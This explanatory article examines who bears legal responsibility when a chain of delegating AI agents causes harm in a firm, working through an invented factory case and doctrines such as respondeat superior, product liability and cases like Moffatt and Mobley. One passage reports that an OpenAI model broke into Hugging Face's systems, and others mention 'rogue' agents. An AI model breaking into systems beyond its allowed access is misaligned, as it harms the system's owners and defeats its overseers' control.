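# Who is answerable when a chain of delegating AI agents causes harm inside a firm

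## How AI agents delegate inside a firm, and what it means to answer for harm

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal over several steps and acts on other software. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and plan work. One agent can hand part of its task to another, and the two may come from different companies and run on models that other companies trained. When a chain of these handovers causes harm, it is not always obvious who has to bear the loss. Lawyers, regulators, economists and engineers have proposed conflicting answers.

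*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. The software also gives the agent its tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent with tools can do the damage directly.

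### One task on its way down the chain

In this invented case, a manufacturer has bought an orchestrating agent from vendor A, which splits up tasks and hands the parts to other agents. A production manager asks it to get a stopped line running again. It passes the maintenance planning to an operations agent, which is a sub-agent, meaning that it receives its task from another agent and not from a person. The manufacturer's own operations team built the operations agent on lab C's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. To find out whether a worn part is still in the machine, the operations agent consults vendor B's parts-records agent, which returns the record of a different machine with a new part. The operations agent then clears the safety hold, a software lock that keeps the line stopped during maintenance. The line starts, the worn part fails,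 and the line is wrecked at a cost of $10 million.

The case has three versions. In the simplest, the manufacturer itself bears the $10 million loss. In the second, customers who had stored goods beside the line bear it. In the third, the failing line injures a worker.

The sequence from the manager's request to the parts look-up is a delegation chain. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into pieces. Authority is easier to see in software than responsibility, because it takes the form of permissions to read certain data or change certain systems. The operations agent could clear the hold because somebody on the operations team had given it write access to the system that controls holds. With read access alone, the agent could only have recommended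 clearing the hold.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), favours hard limits, such as withheld permissions, over instructions. An agent may misread or ignore a prompt instruction to leave safety holds alone, but it cannot get round a missing permission so easily.

Many chains also have approval points, where the agent stops until a person approves. IMDA distinguishes four settings, from tightest to loosest. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent asks for approval before significant steps, such as writing to a database. In the third, the agent asks only at critical moments, such as before a deletion or a large payment. In the fourth, the agent doesn't ask for approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

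Products differ a good deal in where they put these stops. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Some coding tools asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents stopped only for riskier steps such as logins and payments. HubSpot's Breeze, which firms use to configure their own agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically when data change can run without approval.

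In the manufacturer's case, the operations team had switched off approval for holds it classed as routine. Real firms make comparable choices. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported an August survey by the trade outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents, 56% already allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The survey concerned code and system changes, though, and a safety lock on a factory line is a more serious matter. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries are much stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that advice, the manufacturer erred by giving agents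 this work, before the manager typed anything.

The wrong record caused harm because the next agent took it as true. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, and they give an example in which the bad handover looks ordinary. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately, in plain prose, but without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. They propose a structured form, in which an empty airport field stops the booking until someone fills it. A form with a mandatory machine number might well have prevented the harm on the production line too.

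An agent's position in the chain also limits the information available to it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on accountability for automated decisions, describes agent systems in which the orchestrating agent has nominal authority but little view of how a sub-agent reasons, while the sub-agent has operational control but no wider context. Vendor A's agent never handled the parts record, and the operations agent, which did, had no information about the factory beyond its maintenance task.

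A chain this mixed is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives, found in mid-2026 that firms rarely connected agents by design outside coding. The researchers had not yet seen any firm use explicit protocols to link different agents across several business functions. IMDA, by contrast, describes set-ups with several agents as common. The two accounts may differ partly because of definitions, since a single product that splits its work among copies of one model also counts as a multi-agent system. The tools for building mixed chains are already in place. The median enterprise in another VentureBeat survey ran three orchestration platforms at once, according to Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*.

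Chains can also grow well beyond three agents. In an interview for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes one human task spreading across thousands of sub-agents. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026, stresses that an orchestrating agent may pick its sub-agents while it runs, so that no person chose the combination that did the work.

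### The parties behind the chain

Every agent in the chain has companies and people behind it, and they control different things. The table condenses a longer list in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of Singapore lawyers, academics and company representatives. The last column applies the list to the invented case.

| Party | Controls | Does not control | In the invented case |
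|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and methods, safety tests, built-in limits on output | How others adapt, prompt and use the model | Lab C, plus whoever trained the models inside the vendors' agents |
| Tool provider | How the tool works, its security, who may call it | When an agent calls it, and for what purpose | Vendor B, from the operations agent's side |
| Platform provider | Terms of use, security, which models and applications it hosts | The agents that customers build on it | Any service on which the vendors built their agents |
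| System builder | The agent's instructions, tools, order of steps and guardrails | How the buyer relies on it, and the buyer's data | Vendors A and B, and the operations team |
| Deployer | Permissions, permitted uses, approval points, monitoring | Design flaws in bought systems, failures of outside tools | The manufacturer |
| User | The request, and any checks or approvals that fall to them | The design of the system | The production manager |
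| Outsider | Almost nothing | The whole chain | The customers with stored goods |

One organisation can fill several rows of the table. The manufacturer is a deployer because it puts agents to work for its own purposes, and it is also a system builder because its operations team made one of the agents. This second role weakens any claim that it is only a buyer. The injured worker fits the table badly because they are employed by the deployer but have no more say over the chain than an outsider.

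Lab C's position is also unusual because it has published its model's weights for download, so it cannot cut off a customer who misuses the model, as it could if it only served the model over the internet. Most of the packaged agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, whose developers don't release the weights. Lab C's situation was therefore less typical of commercial products than of agents that firms build in-house.

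Control over a single agent can also be split between a vendor and a firm. Staufer and colleagues regard an agent that a firm configures on a vendor's platform as a joint product. The vendor cannot anticipate every use, the firm cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

### Three senses of "answerable"

A party can answer for harm by paying compensation. This kind of liability concerns which private party owes money to another. Its main purpose is to restore the injured party, as far as money can, to its position before the harm. The threat of having to pay may also make firms more careful.

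A party can also answer to a regulator, a public body that may fine a firm, order changes or stop an activity, even if no victim sues. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places duties on the "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems, and a regulator can act on a breach even if nobody has lost anything. If the line injures a worker, a workplace-safety authority may investigate the manufacturer whether or not the worker is compensated.

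Answering for harm means that a particular person or team has to explain what happened, put it right and may lose pay or position. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable, answerable party for each agent, covering its actions, the business process it runs and the guardrails around it. PwC Singapore's division of labour for a three-agent report-drafting system, reproduced by IMDA, shows how this can look on paper. A use-case owner answers for whether the system should exist at all and for adequate human oversight. A technology-risk team advises on controls, a development team designs and monitors the agents, and the employees who use the drafts must check them before relying on them. Mistakes in drafting are less likely to cause harm, however, because a human reads the report before it goes anywhere. The manufacturer would have needed a named owner for the permission to clear holds.

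A party can be answerable in one of these senses but not in another. The manufacturer's insurer might pay the customers in full while no regulator takes an interest and nobody on the operations team loses even a bonus. Or a manager might lose a job over the approval setting while vendor B, whose agent returned the wrong record, pays nothing.

### The law of compensation in brief

A claim starts with the contract, if there is one. If the manufacturer itself suffers the loss, its claims against vendors A and B will depend heavily on the contracts it signed, including any clause that limits what a vendor owes. The customers may have a contract with the manufacturer but have none with the vendors or lab C, and ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. To claim against anyone they have no contract with, the customers need tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches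 of contract.

Negligence, the most common tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss the law recognises. In the invented case, a court might ask whether a reasonable manufacturer would have let an agent clear a safety hold based on one database record.

Under strict liability, the claimant has to show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The resulting rule makes a landowner liable for the escape of such a dangerous thing even without negligence. The more familiar modern form is product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from a defective product. Whether an agent counts as a product,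 and a wrong record as a defect, depends on the jurisdiction.

Causation links the defendant's conduct to the loss, and the usual first test is whether the loss would have happened without that conduct. Several parties can meet this test at once. The line would have survived if either the wrong record or the write access had been absent. The test is harder to apply to lab C, because nobody can be sure that a different model would have queried the record. All of this depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards which agent did what and on whose instruction. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), the log contains the last agent's call to an outside service but no record of the agent that started the task.

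Foreseeability limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, as IMDA explains for Singapore law. Wrecked machinery is a foreseeable result of lifting a safety hold too early, even if nobody had imagined a mix-up between two machines' records.

When several parties are liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the claimant make any one of them pay all of it, and that party must then recover the others' shares from them. Dividing the loss into shares, by fault or by causal contribution, is called apportionment. Suppose the customers lose $10 million and a court assigns 50% of the loss to the manufacturer, 30% to vendor B and 20% to vendor A, but vendor B is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the customers collect $7 million. Under joint and several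 liability, they can demand all $10 million from the manufacturer, which can recover $2 million from vendor A and, in the simplest form of the rule, bears vendor B's $3 million itself.

There are five views on who should answer for harm in a case like this. Four of them hold responsible, respectively, the firm using the agents, the makers of the models and agents, everyone in the chain according to their control, and named people inside the firm. The fifth is that lawsuits after the harm should not be the main way to make anyone answer for it. The views differ on four questions of fact: whether anyone can establish which agent caused the harm, who could have prevented it, whether the companies that could have prevented it bear the cost, and whether spreading responsibility weakens the incentive to build aligned agents, meaning agents that pursue what their users and developers intend and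 respect the limits they set.

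## The view that the firm using the agents should answer

The manufacturer decided to hand maintenance planning to software. It gave the operations agent write access to the safety holds, switched off the approval step, and would have kept the savings if nothing had gone wrong. Those who hold the deploying firm responsible think these facts largely decide who is answerable. They argue that a firm delegating to software for its own benefit should answer for the software as it already answers for its staff.

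In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that any other rule would give firms a reason to replace careful staff with careless software. A company that pays people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in them. If it were excused when an AI system wrote them, it could save the wages and avoid the liability. The rule also helps victims, because the customers with goods beside the line deal with the manufacturer and have probably never heard of vendor B. Once the manufacturer has paid them, it can pursue the suppliers it picked, unless their contracts disclaim the loss.

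### How an employer answers for staff

This view is modeled on respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. US courts often word the rule as the American Law Institute does in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a private summary of case law that has no binding force unless a court adopts it. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, the Arizona Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's test for what falls within the scope of work.

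Suppose a human planner had read the wrong record and cleared the hold. A customer suing the manufacturer would have to prove three things. First, the planner was negligent, because the employer answers for someone else's wrong. Second, the planner was an employee, which means the firm controlled, or had the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. Third, the planner was acting within the scope of employment, which means doing assigned work or something else under the firm's control. The manufacturer would then have to pay, however well it had hired, trained and supervised the planner. A claim that the employer was itself careless is separate, as Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains.

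The employer is not liable for harm an employee causes while on a "frolic", which under the Restatement means an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A planner who starts the line at midnight to make parts for a cousin's garage is on a frolic. Clearing the hold early because the production manager is impatient is not a frolic, even if company rules forbid it.

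A firm is less answerable for independent contractors. If it hires an outside business and lets that business decide how to do the job, it generally does not answer for the business's carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that, to decide whether the business is a contractor, courts look at the contract and at how much control the hiring firm exercised. If it is a contractor, the hiring firm answers only for its own fault, such as choosing the contractor without reasonable checks or failing to supervise it. Courts make exceptions for some duties that they think are too important to hand over. The usual example is especially dangerous work.

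Vendor B's parts-records agent looks more like a contractor than an employee. The manufacturer gets records from it on request but cannot see how it searches or rewrite its instructions. The operations agent is much closer to an employee, since the manufacturer's team wrote its instructions, set its permissions and could have switched it off at any time. Vendor A's orchestrating agent falls between the two, because vendor A designed it and the manufacturer configures it.

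Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on hiring software, points out that the Restatement's test is the right to control, whether or not it is exercised. Chang argues that a customer keeps that right if it can cancel the contract, reconfigure features, audit the results and override them, even if it never looks inside the product. This seems to define control too broadly, since almost any customer of any service can cancel it or ignore its output. Chang acknowledges that some courts are stricter. One federal appeals court contrasted the "minimal level of control" that makes somebody an agent with the "much more significant and intrusive" control that makes an agent an employee.

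In the factory, the operations agent cleared the hold, and vendor B's agent never acted on the production line. If the law treats clearing the hold as an act of the manufacturer's own staff, the manufacturer is answerable to the customers however vendor B is classified. Vendor B's classification then affects only who else must help pay the damages.

### A program is not a person

That condition may not be met, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" agrees to act on behalf of another "person" and under the other's control. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's reporter, or chief drafter, applied this definition to software in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, written shortly before the Restatement appeared. She wrote that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. It is an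 instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

This takes a defence away from the firm. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic, because a malfunction is a failure of the user's own equipment, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it. The manufacturer therefore could not argue that its operations agent had gone off on business of its own.

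But the claimant also loses something if the agent is treated as equipment rather than as an employee. A firm pays for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did everything right, whereas a claimant in negligence over failed equipment usually has to show that the firm chose, maintained or used it carelessly. If the operations agent had cleared holds correctly for two years, under sensible checks, before this one mistake, the manufacturer might not have to pay for it, though it would have to pay if a human planner had slipped in the same way. DeMott's examples mostly concern contracts, where the difference hardly matters because a deal made through a program binds its user anyway. In a claim over wrecked goods, the difference could decide the case.

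Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, agree that AI programs are not themselves responsible actors. To get around the problem, they propose that courts judge the people and companies using AI by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone intended. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. In the factory case, a court would consider whether a human planner would have been careless to clear the hold on the strength of one record. If so, the manufacturer would answer for it.

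Some legal rules require proof of intention or knowledge, and a firm might hope to escape liability because its software has neither. Ayres and Balkin reply that such rules mostly exist to protect human liberty. For instance, US law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation suits so that people are not afraid to speak. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued. Where the law does require intention, they propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion, using more recent evidence that AI agents persist in goals and form strategies. They argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or firms, and even treat it as intentional for particular purposes, without making the system a legal person.

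Ayres and Balkin are not entirely consistent about whether a firm that took reasonable care would still be liable. In some passages they ascribe the program's conduct to whoever stands in the principal's position, which would work much like respondeat superior. In others they require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and implement the program, which is ordinary negligence and leaves the gap open. They would also hold designers to a duty of care, and where one AI agent prompts another to produce a defamatory statement, they prefer an approach modelled on product liability. Most prompts in a long delegation chain come from other agents, so that approach would often extend liability beyond the deploying firm to the makers.

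The comparison with staff is weak in another respect. Liability is supposed to make employers train, watch and reward their employees better, but Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring, incentives and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This is a good reason to doubt that liability will make firms supervise agents better. It is a weaker reason to exempt firms from liability, because a firm that cannot supervise an agent can still decline to give it write access to safety holds.

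A legislature could close the gap by dropping the requirement of fault. A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. It was written after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the proposal, a firm could not avoid liability by downloading and running an open-weight model. The post reasons that a party with full responsibility spends its money on preventing harm, while a party that pays only if careless spends some of it on procedures that make it look blameless. One commenter adds that a negligence rule can discourage testing, because a firm that finds a risk and goes ahead has produced evidence against itself.

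The post would extend the rule to criminal law, and commenters attacked that part hardest. One said that a dog's owner should pay for a bite, but that nobody would prosecute the owner for biting. Another noted that the law does not apply strict liability to machines that malfunction. The strongest objection to civil liability is that a firm could place its agents in a shell company with few assets, so victims would win judgments that nobody paid.

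The post uses "deploys" to mean running the model. Its example is Anthropic, which would answer for Claude even on Google's hardware. The manufacturer would answer for the operations agent if it runs lab C's downloaded model itself. Vendor B, or a lab hosting the model for vendor B, would answer for the wrong record. Most packaged agents use models whose developers don't release the weights, so the proposal would also often make a model developer liable rather than the firm that set the agent to work.

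### What courts and legislatures have done so far

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and, as Schneier recounts, held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate. *Moffatt* therefore does not show that a firm is answerable for its software even when it has been careful. The case was also a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

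A German court went further in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction, as Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left the victims with no legal remedy. Each violation of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000.

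The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A firm whose agent passes on a false record might otherwise make the same argument against whoever relied on it. Google told reporters that the decision was not final and announced an appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. The ruling is less helpful on how to divide responsibility within a chain. Google built the model, designed the product and ran it, so the court did not have to choose between developer and deployer.

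California has barred Air Canada's kind of excuse by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The act creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. It expressly allows other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

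If the factory were in California, AB 316 would bar the manufacturer from defending itself by saying that the operations agent acted on its own. The manufacturer could still argue that vendor B's bad record caused the loss. The same ban would apply to the vendors and lab C, and they too could argue that someone else caused the loss. AB 316 therefore supports the claim that some company must answer, but gives no reason for or against choosing the deployer.

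Foreseeability is the other argument that AB 316 leaves open. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on injuries by autonomous agents, predicts that developers will argue a harm was unforeseeable because the path to it was new or obscure, and argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they accepted this. A deployer could try the same argument, but it would not help the manufacturer much, because the wrecked line was foreseeable.

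Federal regulators have added little for cases like this one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, told lawmakers on 15 April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud, but that it should not be an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). In August the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a "dual approach", in which the FTC pursues false statements about AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do. The FTC might therefore take an interest in a vendor that advertised its parts-records agent as infallible, but probably not in a manufacturer whose agent cleared a hold by mistake.

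### When the vendor is the agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US employment case, delegation was the basis for a claim against the software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's applicant-screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was such an agent.

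Chang reports that the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact proceed. Those claims allege that the software disproportionately shut out protected groups, regardless of intent. The judge reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and so did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

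*Mobley* avoids the personhood problem because Workday, the vendor, is a company and therefore a legal person. The court could treat it as an agent without deciding anything about the program. Even so, the employers remain liable for their own discriminatory practices. In Connecticut, a law in force since 1 October 2026 also bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

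Chang wants courts to decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much its product influences the hiring decision. A vendor would count as an agent if its software screens people out or makes recommendations that recruiters almost never override, but not if it supplies a searchable database. California adopted a similar idea in its employment regulations of October 2025, under which anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf is an agent, even if they do so through an automated system. The publisher of an open-weight model would not be an agent under Chang's test because the employer has delegated nothing to it, so liability would stay with the firm that runs the model.

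Under that test, lab C would not be the manufacturer's agent. Vendor B is harder to classify because it only supplied a record, as a database company does, but the operations agent acted on the record without question, like a recruiter who approves every recommendation. Chang's test is also a way of interpreting statutes that mention agents. The customers would have no such statute in a claim over wrecked goods, so they would need to show that vendor B was itself negligent or had sold a defective product.

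*Mobley* remains undecided. The judge provisionally allowed a nationwide group action on age discrimination in May 2025, and in June 2026 refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the group action. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. It argues that its customers switch on and configure the features and their recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the judge accepts that argument, claimants against other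 vendors may also have to prove how each customer had set up the product, which would make large group actions much harder.

### The three versions of the factory case

When the manufacturer itself loses the $10 million, respondeat superior does not apply because there is no outside victim. The manufacturer bears the loss, except for whatever it can recover under its contracts. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) separates voluntary reliance on AI from harm to outsiders, because the two kinds of victim differ so much in how much control they have. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, while a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved. The manufacturer, like the driver, chose to rely on AI. Leaving it with the loss seems fair for the approval setting and the write access, which it chose. It is harsher for the wrong record, since the manufacturer could not inspect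 vendor B's system, although it could have required a second source before lifting a hold.

The view is most persuasive when customers lose their goods, because they had no say over the chain and can identify the manufacturer at once. Even if a court treats the operations agent as a mere tool, the customers can point to the manufacturer's own decision to let software lift a safety lock on the basis of one record, without anyone's approval. They would have a much weaker claim against a firm that had tested its agent thoroughly and had a person oversee it, so a no-fault rule would change the outcome in that case. No version of the view helps customers if the manufacturer is insolvent, unless they can also claim against the companies further up the chain.

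The injured worker is a difficult case for this view, because in most of the United States an employee usually cannot sue the employer over a workplace injury. In exchange, the employer funds workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays medical costs and part of lost wages without proof of fault. The bar on suing covers the employer's negligence whether the operations agent resembles an employee or a tool. There are exceptions, typically for injuries that the employer meant to cause, but leaving an approval step switched off would not normally qualify. The rules differ in other countries, and in England an injured employee can sue the employer for negligence.

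The bar does not protect suppliers, so a badly injured worker who wants more than the scheme pays, for instance for pain and suffering, has a strong reason to sue vendor A, vendor B or lab C. In many states, a supplier that loses such a case cannot recover a share from the employer. The manufacturer, which set the permissions and switched off the approvals, might then pay only through its insurance premiums, while vendor B faced the full claim. For the most serious kind of harm, US law therefore comes close to doing the opposite of what this view recommends.

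### When agents choose other agents while they run

Now suppose that vendor A's orchestrating agent found the parts-records agent in a public directory during the job, and nobody at the manufacturer knew that vendor B existed. Critics of firm liability can argue that the manufacturer never authorized vendor B's agent to act for it, and the law on human agents gives them some support. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority from the principal, so an employee who secretly pays a stranger to do the work does not make the stranger the employer's agent.

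The orchestrating agent would often still have actual authority. Somebody at the manufacturer turned on, or left on, a setting that let it engage outside services, and a general permission can cover a particular choice that no person made. If the firm did set limits, it may still be bound by apparent authority, which is the power an agent has when outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the principal has done, that the agent is authorised.

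DeMott discusses two cases that show its limits. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a recording company let its representative engage singers for promotional recitals. He had authority to promise payment only out of the takings, but he promised it unconditionally, as was normal in the trade. The court held the company to the deal. In a 2006 case, a seller handed over railcars to a man who wrote from a company's email domain. The court held that an email address alone was no sign of authority to buy railcars. A firm that sends out an agent with a payment account and a purchasing role looks more like Edison's company. But both cases concern contracts, and they would help vendor B collect its fee more than they would help the customers.

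For the customers' claim, the better answer is that the objection applies rules for persons to a program. If the orchestrating agent is an instrument, it appointed nobody. The manufacturer used a tool that called another company's tool, and the court has to decide whether that use was careless. Gabison and Xian reach a similar result through the law on principals. When a person picks the original AI agent badly, the claim is for negligent selection. Once that agent picks others, they think the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. The manufacturer could have restricted the orchestrating agent to approved vendors, or blocked any record from an unknown source from lifting a safety hold.

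This still leaves a gap, because a claimant has to show that the missing care would have made a difference. If vendor B had a good reputation and excellent past performance, an approved list would have included it, and the same wrong record would have arrived. The customers would then have to find some other fault in how the manufacturer ran the chain, or turn to the companies that made the agents.

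## The view that the makers of models and agents should answer

Vendor B's agent returned the record of the wrong machine. The manufacturer could have added a second check or bought a different service, but only vendor B could change how its agent matches records to machines. People who hold makers responsible argue that whoever can remove a fault should pay for the harm it causes. Senator Josh Hawley made a version of this argument when he and Senator Dick Durbin proposed a liability bill in 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, he points out that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child, and asks why AI should be different.

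Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, makes the economic case for holding developers answerable. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, while outsiders struggle to find a defect in an opaque system, let alone fix it. Developers can also spread the cost of harm through prices. If one in 10,000 of vendor B's customers loses $10 million each year to a wrong record, the vendor can cover the losses by charging every customer an extra $1,000 a year, whereas a customer left with the whole loss might go out of business.

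Makers also hold most of the evidence. The customers with goods beside the line have never seen vendor B's test results or lab C's training data. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, cites this in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), as a reason to stop requiring proof of fault for the worst harms. The institute adds that large developers use their contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

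Herbosch thinks users should share responsibility with makers, and that a user's share should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. If a doctor knows a diagnostic tool's error rate but still relies on the tool blindly, it makes little sense to blame only the developer. Under this rule, vendor B would bear the risk of any mix-ups it had not disclosed.

### What counts as a defect in an agent

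American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute set out in a 1998 restatement. One is a manufacturing defect, a departure from the maker's own design, like a loose bolt in one car out of ten thousand. The maker is liable for such a defect no matter how careful the maker was. Copies of software are normally identical, so this kind of defect is rare in agents. It could arise if vendor B garbled the factory's files while loading them, so that two machines ended up with the same number.

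A design defect is a flaw shared by every copy of a product, and the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is fairly easy to show for the handover between vendor B's agent and the operations agent, since requiring a machine number is cheap and familiar. It is much harder to show against lab C, because the claimant would have to prove that different training would have made the model check the number, at an acceptable cost and without making it worse at other work, and few victims could pay for the experiment needed to prove that.

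Herbosch observes that most harmful outputs come from training rather than production errors, so courts will usually treat them as design defects. "Strict" product liability for an agent therefore often resembles negligence in practice. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable without fault. This would help victims, but a court would still have to decide which data were poor, and it is hard to see how it could do so without asking what a reasonable developer would have used.

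A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Vendor B could have warned buyers that its agent sometimes confuses machines of the same model. But in a delegation chain, another agent receives the record, and a warning that an engineer read in a manual months earlier will not stop that agent from acting on it. Vendor B would do better to attach a confidence score to each record, though this works only if the operations team has programmed its agent to stop when the score is low.

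Causation is another obstacle, and Herbosch borrows a solution from medical malpractice law. Suppose a better-designed agent would have caught the mix-up in 40% of such cases. Under the ordinary test, customers who lost $10 million get nothing, because the harm would probably have happened anyway. Under the "loss of chance" approach, they get 40% of their loss, or $4 million. If the figure were 60%, they would get the full $10 million under the ordinary test but only $6 million under loss of chance. The approach suits agents quite well because engineers can rerun a task many times and count the failures. However, only some courts accept it, mostly in medical cases.

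All this assumes that an agent is a product, which American courts have not settled. The 1998 restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two people who relied on it needed liver transplants. The judges accepted that aeronautical charts, which they likened to a compass, could be products, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app, but not over the ideas it expressed.

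Vendor B would say that it supplied information, like the mushroom book. The customers would say that its agent is a technical tool for finding the right record, much closer to a chart. The customers' argument seems stronger, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents address who pays for harm by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be.

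### Who assembled a system that assembled itself?

Lab C would have another defence, even if its model is a product. Under the component-parts rule, a supplier is liable only if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a larger product and that combination was defective. Courts reason that if suppliers of sound components were liable for whatever others built with them, a valve maker would have to become an expert in every machine that contains a valve.

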